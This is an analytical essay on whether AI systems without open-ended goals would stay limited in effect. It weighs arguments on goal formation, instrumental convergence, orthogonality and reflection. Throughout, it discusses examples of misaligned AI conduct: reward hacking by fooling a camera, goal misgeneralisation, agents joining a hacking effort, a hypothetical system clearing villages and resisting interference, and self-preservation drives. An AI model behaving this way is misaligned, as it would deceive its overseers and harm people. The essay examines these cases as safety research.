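# Would an AI system without open-ended goals remain limited in its effects?

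## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. One recurring dispute in the field is whether a very capable AI system would have only limited effects on the world if it lacked a broad aim of the kind people have. Some writers expect that it would. Critics reply that broad aims can arise in a system without anyone planning them, or that a system can change the world a great deal without having any.

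The chess program Stockfish has an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 3700, against a human record of 2882, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. That gives it theoretical odds of a hundred to one against Magnus Carlsen at his best. Yet Stockfish only analyzes positions on a board. It does not look for opponents, and a faster computer would only make it play better chess. An agent told by its owner to make a company prosper has a much wider task, because prices, staff, patents, rivals, tax law and ultimately almost anything else can affect how the company does.

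In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) contrasts two AI systems given nearly the same instruction. In the usual argument for AI risk, as she outlines it, a system whose sole objective is to maximise revenue earns money for its company for a while, then gains enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society. In her alternative, a system that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible plans and forecasts like a person in that job. It never builds nanotechnology to control people's brains, because its designers did not shape it to behave that way. The two systems differ in the goal they end up with and how single-mindedly they pursue it.

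### Goals, and whose they are

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. People have no drive to do it, but it prevents trouble that would get in the way of much else they want. Bostrom also argues that some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, help with a wide range of final goals. He calls this thesis instrumental convergence.

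The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, finds it increasingly useful to take the "intentional stance" towards AI agents. The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and means describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals when that helps to predict its behaviour. Levine thinks it is a mistake to attribute goals to calculators and compilers, where the goal belongs to the person using them. But if an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator will ask what it was trying to do. Sometimes the goal doesn't come from an operator. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*,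 adopt much the same convention and add that it doesn't presuppose consciousness.

Where a system's goals come from depends on how its developers make it. In reinforcement learning, they score the results of the system's actions instead of writing a goal into it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, uses the field's definition of an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or a time-out. At each step the system chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. In the simplest case, the rewards of an episode add up to its return, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the last step. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numerical settings inside the system to make actions that led to a higher return more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which may not be what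 the trainers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that people rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

Developers train a language-model agent differently. They first train a large neural network to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, commonly with rewards that reflect human judgements of its answers. The result is a chatbot, which stops after each answer. To turn it into an agent, they put the model inside a program that runs a loop. The model writes the next step, and the program carries it out, for example by opening a web page or running code, then returns the result to the model as text. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, let users get GPT-4 to state goals, form plans and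 act on them entirely in writing. Such an agent usually receives its goal as an instruction, which leaves open what, if anything, it pursues for its own sake. It could be pursuing the result the instruction describes, or obedience itself.

A design objective is what people built or trained a system to do well at, which may differ from any goal the system itself has. The term comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, which illustrates it with insects. Evolution gave ants the instincts to sustain complex societies, though no ant needs any notion of a society. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction using a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, even though the cap does no searching itself.

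A trained system that has a goal may have the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained on mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores throughout training, so no one can tell from the scores which goal the agent has learned. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects.

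### Three ways for a goal to be open-ended

Writers tend to combine several properties when they call a goal broad or unlimited. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, use "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, many tasks or unprecedented situations. It helps to separate these properties because a goal can have one without the others.

Reach is how much of the world a goal concerns. The goal of getting one emergency message to every phone on Earth within the hour has enormous reach, but it lapses after an hour, and nothing remains to do once every phone has the message. Time horizon is how far into the future a goal extends. The goal of keeping one jar sealed for a hundred years has a very long horizon, though it involves a single object and ends on a known date. A goal has no stopping point if no result ever fully meets it. The goal of scoring as many points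 as possible on one pinball machine in five minutes has little reach and a short horizon, but it has no stopping point because a higher score would always be better.

Bostrom's examples mix these properties. Counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay is a goal limited to one place, and it ends at the last grain. Calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely has no time limit or stopping point, but it concerns only one number. Maximising paperclips throughout the part of the universe that an AI system could ever affect is open-ended in all three ways. Making 32 paperclips seems open-ended in none of them, though Bostrom doubts that this goal alone would keep a powerful agent's behaviour modest.

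Goals of maintaining a condition also lack a stopping point, though in a milder way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which guide an agent to a target such as a car's destination, from invariant goals, which the agent must maintain continuously. Keeping a safe distance from other traffic would be an invariant goal. The car never completes this goal, but it can fully satisfy it at every moment, and then gains nothing by doing more.

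A bounded task, the opposite of an open-ended goal, is limited in subject, time and resources, and has a point at which it is done. In *Task goal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. The limit on effort is needed even when the other two are in place, because an agent confined to one room and one afternoon might still find that each extra bit of effort improved the outcome slightly, and so keep working harder until it could do no more.

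Researchers also use "time horizon" as a measure of an AI system's ability. In this sense, it is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the system completes with some fixed reliability, such as 50%. A system could complete tasks that take people many hours without having any goal that extends past the end of each task.

### Capability and impact

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it to a task, and impact is how much the world changes because the system is in use. A very capable system can have little impact. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, plays at roughly 3500 Elo, yet people still play chess at about the same strength and in about the same style as before, though they may push the h-pawn a little more often. The same essay estimates that an ordinary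 grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero if the program started without its queen, so even within the game, results depend on a player's resources as well as skill.

Grace illustrates the point with two people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America, can get drinks from across the oceans. His advantage comes from accumulated knowledge, trade and institutions, very little of which he made. If the same holds for AI systems, their impact will depend heavily on the access and rights that people give them. A system with modest abilities can also have large effects. Levine describes content recommenders whose makers judge success by the time users spend on the platform. Posts that leave people angry or anxious can score well on that measure, and ranking posts takes far less skill than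 playing champion-level chess.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system's capability also does not determine its goals, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom claims only that such combinations are logically possible, not that they are easy to build. Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

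*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) traces human goals to biological drives, social pressures and the elaboration of earlier goals, and contrasts them with the goals of current AI systems, which designers specify. Here, a purpose is socially embedded when a person learns it from other people, shares it with them and carries it out through them. Somebody who sets out to build a great company has usually learned the ambition from parents, teachers or rivals, shares it with partners, and depends on employees, banks and courts to achieve it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes a goal that emerges from lived practice and builds on what individuals and institutions have negotiated over time. Such purposes can widen. Ngo and colleagues observe that humans evolved and grow up seeking the approval of the people around them, and that some go on to seek it from strangers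 across the world or from later generations.

### The limiting argument

This report uses three premises to reconstruct the argument that a system without a broad purpose would stay limited. Jebari and Lundborg come close to making this argument, but their own conclusion is about whether a specialised system can become a general agent, meaning one able to act in many different kinds of situation.

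1. A system acts beyond its task only if some goal gives it a reason to.
2. A system without an open-ended purpose has no such goal.
3. A system has a large impact only if it acts beyond its task.

Suppose a system has no open-ended purpose. By the second premise, it has no goal that gives it a reason to act beyond its task. By the first, it therefore does not act beyond its task, and by the third, its impact is not large. The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

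For the first premise to hold, "acts" has to mean sustained, directed behaviour, because a robot that falls down the stairs has left its task without any goal to explain it. To apply the argument to actual machines, a defender also has to claim that AI systems lack open-ended purposes. Defenders typically reason that people get such purposes from evolution and social life, and that AI systems have been through neither.

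Most critics attack the second premise, whose strength depends on what "purpose" means. If it means the design objective, the premise is weak because, as in the red-door maze, training a system for one job can give it a different goal, which may be broader than the job. If it means the system's own final goals, that mismatch doesn't refute the premise, but developers who know only what they trained a system to do cannot tell whether the argument covers it. Another objection applies to both meanings. Even a modest final goal may give a system reason to gather resources or keep itself running, because these help with almost anything.

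The argument must also use "open-ended" in the same sense throughout, and the second premise is more plausible in some senses than in others. Grace argues that a chess player who cares most about winning the current game has no reason to stop while the clock is running and build up resources for stronger play later. If she is right, a short horizon can remove the reason to reach beyond the task, even if the goal is open-ended in other ways. Goals with wide reach and a short horizon should therefore be considered separately from goals with narrow reach and a long horizon.

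A separate objection is that the third premise is false, even if the first two are true. *AGI safety from first principles* says that AI systems could gain power without aiming at it, for instance because people give it to them. Its example is an agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. Levine describes how competition pushes people to hand over power in this way. In his scenario, a trading bot outperforms human traders, although its creators cannot say why. Over time, firms that delegate to such systems drive out firms that do not, which changes the market even though each bot only trades.

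## Whether a system with narrow desires can broaden them by itself

The argument that a system's effects will stay limited applies only while the system has no open-ended goals. A chess program that has none today might acquire one later, perhaps as a side effect of becoming far more capable. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (October 2020), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that no program could acquire such a goal by itself. Their main example is AlphaZero, which they expect to keep playing only board games however strong it becomes.

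Jebari and Lundborg argue against a suggestion in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes. Many stories about dangerous AI need something like this because, as they note, Robin Hanson and others doubt that anyone will build general agency into AI on purpose. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish two ways it could emerge unintentionally. In spontaneous emergence, a specialised system becomes a general agent as it improves itself. In accidental emergence, researchers build a general agent while believing it to be a specialised one, and its broad goal becomes apparent only once it has learned enough to act on it. They claim that spontaneous emergence cannot happen. They consider accidental emergence unlikely, but do not defend that view at length.

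### Why AlphaZero would stay on the board

Their case against spontaneous emergence has four steps:

1. An agent needs both beliefs and desires in order to act.
2. Contact with the world can correct an agent's beliefs, but not its desires.
3. Left to itself, an agent can therefore gain new desires only by deriving them from desires it already has.
4. A desire confined to one domain yields only further desires within that domain.

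If all this is right, a specialised agent that nobody interferes with stays specialised, whatever it learns.

A standard philosophical account of action, usually traced to David Hume, compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A more detailed map helps a traveller reach a destination but doesn't provide one. On this account, a system that gets better at processing information improves its beliefs but doesn't gain new desires as a result.

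Beliefs and desires also respond differently to evidence. Someone who believes that it is raining can drop the belief on seeing a dry street, but the same sight gives someone who wishes for rain no reason to stop wishing. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire disposes an agent to make the world match it. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that only an agent's existing desires can reinforce a new one. For example, a gardener may come to want rain, but only because she already wants her beans to grow.

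One account defines a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes likely to bring something about. It calls a desire productive if it can direct behaviour in many more kinds of situation than other desires can. A rabbit's hunger is productive. When the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, hunger gives it the more specific desire to eat the salad, and in another place hunger would give it a different desire. Productivity depends on the variety of the situations rather than their number. On the measure of diversity that the account borrows, a set of situations is more diverse the less a situation picked at random from it tends to resemble its closest match in the set. Millions of chess positions might therefore have rather little diversity.

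A thermostat is at the narrow end of the scale. According to Jebari and Lundborg, it only desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a threshold, and has no desire about the room. If it wanted the room to be comfortable, it would be stupid to leave the blinds open on a hot afternoon. Sunlight on the thermometer can also set it off in a cool room, which surprises its owner but is still within its instructions.

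They describe AlphaZero as wanting to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position under the rules of chess. From this desire it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. It does not have the desire to win chess matches, which would generate more new desires. With enough beliefs about the world, a system that wanted to win matches would persuade people to play. Arbital, an online reference on AI safety, similarly argues that a superintelligence that strongly wanted to win a real-world game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player.

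A desire to maximise the number of paperclips can motivate almost any kind of behaviour, even though it sounds as narrow as AlphaZero's desire. If a paperclip maker believed that people would try to stop it, it could form a desire to remove the threat. If it thought that beating AlphaZero would get it more paperclips, it would want to learn chess. But Jebari and Lundborg think that no improvement in AlphaZero's chess could make it want paperclips.

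### Whether AlphaZero is superintelligent

Jebari and Lundborg want to separate intelligence from generality, so their December 2019 preprint defines intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires. By that definition, a machine could be superintelligent and still do only one thing, although the word "superintelligence" usually suggests an agent that can do nearly anything. They count AlphaZero as superintelligent with regard to chess, and a cat as a very general agent of modest intelligence.

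The published article cites the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose paper on machine intelligence is absent from the preprint's references. Critics object that the article describes their measure as an agent's ability to achieve "its goals" in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter wrote only "goals", and *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes them correctly. The added "its" matters because, if intelligence means success at whatever goals an agent happens to have, any agent with an easy enough goal counts as highly intelligent. An agent that wants only to do nothing would outperform every human being, because people eventually have to eat. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result by scoring an agent across many different goals, and AlphaZero would score poorly on it.

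*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that even in chess, people can still judge some positions better than Stockfish does, although the engine would beat any of them in a game. Its example is a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything, while Black can keep moving the king for the rest of the game. A person can see at once that this is a draw.

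Jebari and Lundborg could drop the word "superintelligent" without changing any of their four steps. But the dispute exposes a weakness in their example. AlphaZero lacks both broad desires and broad abilities, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which lack limits it to board games. A better test would be a system that knew a great deal about the world and could act in it, but wanted only to win at chess.

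Jebari and Lundborg's own definition of desire suggests that such a system might act outside the game. If an agent is disposed to take whatever actions it believes will lead to a winning position, and it believes that a bribed opponent would play badly, then it is disposed to offer a bribe. The desire to arrange pieces on a digital board does not rule this out, so long as the bribed opponent makes legal moves. AlphaZero does not attempt bribery because it has no beliefs about opponents or money. To keep the desire itself confined, Jebari and Lundborg would have to describe it even more narrowly, for instance as a desire to select the move that the system's calculations rate highest. That may well be a fair description of AlphaZero, but it would mean that something other than the domain of chess confines the desire.

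### Iron Ore AI and the problem of hidden breadth

The claim that a desire cannot produce another desire more productive than itself also seems to have everyday counterexamples. Suppose a woman wants a particular house. She therefore comes to want money, and this new desire affects what she does at work, at the bank and in the supermarket. It appears to be much more productive than her desire for the house. Jebari and Lundborg can answer that wanting the house was a productive desire all along, because it could always produce the desire for money once she learned what houses cost. This answer protects the claim but makes it close to true by definition. It also means that nobody can judge how productive a desire is by watching an agent that still knows very little.

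Their own thought experiment illustrates this. Iron Ore AI has the desire to produce pig iron from iron ore, few beliefs and limited intelligence, so its makers take it for a specialised system. It then improves itself and learns that there is a lot of ore under people's homes, and that the most effective way to get it is to remove the settlements. It also works out that the inhabitants will resent this and starts to plan how to stop them from interfering.

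Jebari and Lundborg classify this as accidental emergence, because they think Iron Ore AI was a general agent from the beginning, much like a dog, and only its low intelligence held it back. They agree that building it would be reckless, but think a mistake is unlikely to produce something so sophisticated. The distinction between the two kinds of emergence makes little difference to the people living above the ore, since in both cases a machine that seemed harmless became more intelligent and started to clear villages. If the argument against spontaneous emergence is sound, the machine must have had the wrong desire at the start, but the argument does not help its makers recognise such a desire in time.

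Jebari and Lundborg judge how broad a machine's desires are by looking at its actual instructions instead of the aim people ascribe to it. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, follows rules such as turning at a random angle when it bumps into something. It is not literally trying to clean a room. They use the same reasoning to answer an objection they credit to Linda Linsefors. An automated lawnmower might discover that sticks jam its blades, and so form a desire to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that this would happen only if the lawnmower wanted something as broad as a well-kept lawn, and they see no reason to think real machines do.

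One could respond that a Roomba has no desires, and that it is enough to say people designed it to clean floors. A robot whose code makes it twitch is different from one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before it breaks, and only the second would have any use for a spare battery. Whether the Roomba has desires is mostly a dispute about words, because both sides agree that it will not form plans.

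Reading the instructions works for a machine whose engineers wrote the rules by hand. It works much less well for a trained neural network such as AlphaZero, in which no line of code states what the system is after. The judgement that nobody would build an Iron Ore AI by mistake is also less convincing now. An operator can give a language-model agent an instruction as broad as "produce pig iron from iron ore" in one sentence, and the agent will plan how to carry it out. Even if the agent only wants to obey, starting it takes no sophisticated work.

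### Self-preservation, pain and natural selection

Jebari and Lundborg also consider whether any goal would lead a clever enough system to protect itself. They discuss an example from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a program steers a character through a maze and earns a reward when the character saves some sheep, but a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says that the program learns that it cannot save sheep if the wolf kills it, and so acquires a desire to preserve its life. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the program has learned only which sequence of left, right, up and down moves scores best. If it wanted to preserve itself, it would also avoid other predators in the maze, and they say that it would not.

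Whether a program with narrow desires would broaden them depends on how it learned. A program that has practised in only one maze may have memorised a route. If the maze and its predators changed with every attempt, that would fail, and the program would have to learn something more like avoiding danger. Jebari and Lundborg concede that a desire to maximise the number of paperclips in the world, unlike the desire they ascribe to this program, might produce a desire for self-preservation.

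The paper makes a similar argument about pain. A program penalized for losing at chess learns only about chess, and its developers would have to define a new penalty before it could learn Tetris. An animal that burns itself learns to avoid many things that resemble what burned it. An agent must already be very general to know what avoiding pain involves in a natural environment, even though "avoid pain" sounds like a specific instruction.

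Natural selection looks like a more serious counterexample, since it turned simple, specialised organisms into general agents such as dogs and people. Jebari and Lundborg answer that selection pressure changed these organisms from outside, like a programmer, over billions of years, so the organisms did not make themselves general. They accept that an AI system could become more general in this way without human involvement, but they think it improbable because evolutionary computation, which breeds programs by variation and selection, is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it towards particular traits. Researchers do guide the training of AI systems, though, so this reply does not rule out that a guided search could produce general agents whose desires nobody specified.

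### Deriving a desire and installing one

If every desire came from an earlier desire, no agent could have a first one. Jebari and Lundborg avoid this regress by allowing desires to come from an external influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A system can therefore gain a desire either by working out that something would help it get what it already wants, or because some process changes the system itself. For example, a neural network that learns to play the strategy game StarCraft starts with random settings and isn't trying to do anything. After training, it tries to win. The optimiser, or learning algorithm, installed that desire, and the network did not derive it from anything it wanted earlier.

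This matters because Jebari and Lundborg rule out broader desires only when they arise from within, and whether they do depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the agent is the network alone and the optimiser is separate, the desire to win at StarCraft came from outside. If the agent includes both, so that it plays, checks its results and adjusts itself, the desire came from within. The abstract of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* explains an endogenous process as self-improvement, and AlphaZero became strong by playing against itself and learning from the results. It would be odd to deny that this is self-improvement because the learning algorithm is in a different part of the program.

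Jebari and Lundborg could say that a network and its optimiser already form a general agent, since the optimiser can adapt the network to so many tasks, and that no specialised agent therefore becomes general during training. But Bostrom had search processes of this kind in mind when he wrote about spontaneous emergence. If these count as general agents, he never claimed that a specialised agent could become general, and Jebari and Lundborg are arguing against a position he did not hold. Calling an optimiser an agent is also a very loose use of the word, since an optimiser follows a fixed procedure and has no view of the world.

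Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion holds for a system that has finished training and can only reason from the desires it has. A copy of AlphaZero with frozen settings will not start to want paperclips, and writers who imagine a narrow program becoming ambitious merely by getting better at its job have not explained where its new desires would come from. Jebari and Lundborg take this as good news, because it suggests that people can monitor and limit the creation of general agents. The argument is much less reassuring about systems still in training, where an optimiser may produce wider desires than anyone intended. It also doesn't cover a language model that picks up habits of pursuing goals from text by people who have goals.

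### Changing a goal by thinking about it

A finished system might still change its desires if it could reflect on them. Many writers on AI risk deny that a rational agent would change its final goal by reflecting. The agent judges every action by how well it serves its present goal, and giving up that goal is usually a poor way to achieve it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and rejects it. If the finality argument is sound, it supports the limiting argument in one respect, because a system with a narrow final goal would have a reason to keep it. The finality argument is also why people worry about an AI system that never stops making paperclips.

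People seem to be an exception. Someone may devote years to a political cause and then give it up for her family. Totschnig reports the usual answer, that evolution and social influence have left people with competing drives and no truly final goal to change. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives the everyday example of a person who wants to start the day early but also wants to stay in bed. By this reasoning, an artificial agent with one well-defined goal would not have such conflicts. Totschnig finds the answer plausible but incomplete, and argues that no goal is ever well-defined enough.

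An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it believes about the world, so learning more can change what the goal means to it. Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which an AI system is about to turn all the paper in the universe, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. The system might decide that a bent piece of wire would not be a paperclip if there were no paper left and nobody to clip it, which would give it a reason to stop well before that point. Petersen thought that precisely specifying the alloy, shape and size might avoid the problem. Totschnig replies that even technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. A modern engineer given an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, would have to decide whether to give up or to guess what the people who wrote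 it would have wanted if they had known better.

Totschnig also argues that a system with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid. This is the weaker of his arguments, because knowing what it takes to justify a goal is different from wanting one's own goal to be justified. Dung draws a similar distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still have no motive to act on them. Dung adds that people's most basic drives may also be unaffected by reflection, since nobody reconsiders the goal of breathing.

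Even if Totschnig is right, it doesn't follow that reflection makes goals broader. In Petersen's example, thinking harder about paperclips leads the system to do less. Totschnig also restricts his claim to general intelligences. A self-driving car can learn only about road traffic, so it cannot discover that driving from one place to another is pointless. He therefore agrees with Jebari and Lundborg about programs such as AlphaZero, but for a different reason. He thinks they keep their goals because they know about only one domain and their knowledge stays fixed while they operate. Language-model agents are not confined to one domain, since their training text covers almost every subject, including goals and AI. The condition of fixed knowledge fits them better, because developers usually don't change a model's weights while it runs.

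Totschnig accuses his opponents of using present-day machines as their model for future AI. The philosopher Segerdahl (2022) doubts that human intelligence is obviously a better model. He suspects that participants in the debate treat projecting the right human self-image onto future AI as a goal in itself, and he asks whether that goal makes sense, but he says he may have misread the debate.

### Thinking about means and thinking about ends

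Müller and Cannon also connect broad understanding with the ability to reconsider goals, and use the connection to attack the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. As they reconstruct it, the argument combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both claims but think each relies on a different meaning of "intelligence". The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach any given goal. If that is right, the two claims cannot be combined to show that AI is dangerous.

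Müller and Cannon ask how a chess program, which has instrumental intelligence, could ever consider anything beyond its eight-by-eight board. They discuss a scenario by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which a computer whose goal is to maximise its chess performance realises that it needs computing power, electricity and to survive. To realise this, the computer must look beyond the problem as its designers posed it. Müller and Cannon compare this ability to an army general's. A general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle to win the war, while a foot soldier only looks for good ways to follow an order.

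Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but they never seem to expect it to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can work out that electricity is relevant to its game, they see no reason why it couldn't also recognise that it should reflect on its goals.

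Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the line is not arbitrary, because all the supposedly general thinking in such scenarios still serves the original goal. A paperclip maximiser could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its current goal is nearly always better.

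He also separates two meanings of "accessible", since a system can consider a thought without accepting it. AlphaGo+++ can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, because a superintelligence can consider anything that people can. It may still reject the idea, just as an intelligent agent rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If utility means games of Go won, a massacre that doesn't change the number of wins has zero utility.

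Häggström's answer explains how a system can look very widely for means without ever questioning its end. This undermines Müller and Cannon's hope that any system clever enough to act outside the game of Go would also be clever enough to reconsider its goal. If Häggström is right, acting outside the game requires only a broad knowledge of the world and a goal that this knowledge can serve, and the final goal can stay as narrow as before. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the desire to win at Go was then productive all along, but this becomes apparent only in a system with enough beliefs.

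In one exception, a system does replace its final goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI system captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. It threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser calculates that obeying means more paperclips, and rewrites its goal. A similar threat or bribe could in principle lead a system with a narrow goal to adopt a much broader one. The system would derive this change from what it already wanted, as Jebari and Lundborg require, but the new goal would not be a means to the old one and could outlast it. However, the system would hardly be broadening its desires by itself, because the change requires another agent with a great deal of power.

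Häggström admits that his reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. But the ideas that make it up have substantial support. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it.

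Dung argues that internalism would not help even if it were true. Strong internalists accept that some people, perhaps including psychopaths, can say all the right things about morality without being motivated to act on them, but conclude that these people are not making genuine moral judgements. They would conclude the same about a superintelligence that said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, but this would not prevent the killing.

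Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of tracing how a system's goal changes over time and asking where it can settle. There might be a limited number of stable goals, a possibility that falls between the view that almost any goal could be stable and the view that every capable mind ends up with the true morality. Developers would then have less choice about a system's eventual goals than orthogonality suggests, but they could still try to start it near a good stable goal.

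### Selection for broader goals

Intelligence itself is one goal that systems might settle on. On this view, narrow goals such as maximising paperclips are logically possible but unstable in very capable minds, because systems with such goals will lose out to others. As a system learns new physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip", a human idea about bent wire, into whatever concepts it now uses. That takes effort that a rival could spend on becoming more capable. If enough systems compete for long enough, those that value intelligence and power for their own sake should win. Humans would be an early example, because the drives for status and exploration that once sent them into the next valley now contribute to building particle accelerators and space rockets. Proponents of this view do not expect the winners to be kind to humans.

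A paperclip maximiser has just as much reason to do science and collect computing power, because both would help it make more paperclips later. Defenders of the selection argument accept this, but doubt that such a motive would survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world. It might not need to survive for long, because a system with a foolish goal could gain a decisive lead once and then suppress every competitor. Defenders answer that staying in control would be an enormous intellectual task, so the pressure to become more intelligent would never end. This is true, but a system with no surviving rivals can put some effort into paperclips without being displaced.

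Another reply is that reflection could make a system more dangerous even if it led the system away from paperclips. A system able to reflect on itself might notice how it differs from people, come to value its own survival, and put itself first in any conflict. Defenders of the selection argument, by contrast, worry more about crude systems with access to laboratories or money than about reflective ones with silly goals. Müller and Cannon similarly accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly.

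Nobody has measured how much effort it takes to translate a thin goal, and it may be tiny compared with everything else a very capable system has to do. The limited evidence from training suggests that narrow goals can persist, though it comes from far simpler systems. Dung mentions video-game programs that learned to collect rewards by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as their designers intended, and competence at the game did not end this pointless behaviour.

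Selection also changes which systems exist without changing what any one of them wants. It is therefore one of the outside influences that Jebari and Lundborg already allow for, and whether it favours broader or narrower goals depends on who does the selecting. Chess engines have competed for decades, and the ones that survive are better at chess and no broader in their goals, because their users want them only to play chess. Developers who discard every system that strays from its task select for narrowness, at least as far as they can detect the straying. The pressure towards broader goals would be strongest among systems that acquire their own resources and make their own successors, with no developer able to discard them.

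## Whether open-ended goals need evolution and society, or can come from training

Natural selection gave people their broad drives without a developer. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, so several writers conclude that these systems will lack broad drives unless someone builds them in, though the writers disagree about what AI systems are missing.

### Survival, rivalry and reproduction

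In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals evolved intelligence, like horns and claws, because it helped them survive and reproduce, and even the simplest nervous systems have these goals built in as instincts. In their view, AI systems had no need of a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

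Zador and LeCun support this by comparing intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone explains dominance-seeking better than intelligence does. The comparison is good evidence that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate its own kind, but weaker evidence about whether it will seek resources, since an orangutan with no interest in rank still needs food. Even if AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, they could still acquire one in another way.

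The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, puts more weight on rivalry. He says that being able to work out how to reach a goal is different from wanting something. In his view, human reasoning comes with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection is a competition. He sees no reason why a robot without that history, even a superhumanly intelligent one, would want to enslave anybody.

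Pinker thinks it is a separate mistake to fear that a machine would follow an order too literally. He argues that such stories require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. This is a good reply to stories about misread wishes, but it doesn't cover a machine that understands the request and has a different goal.

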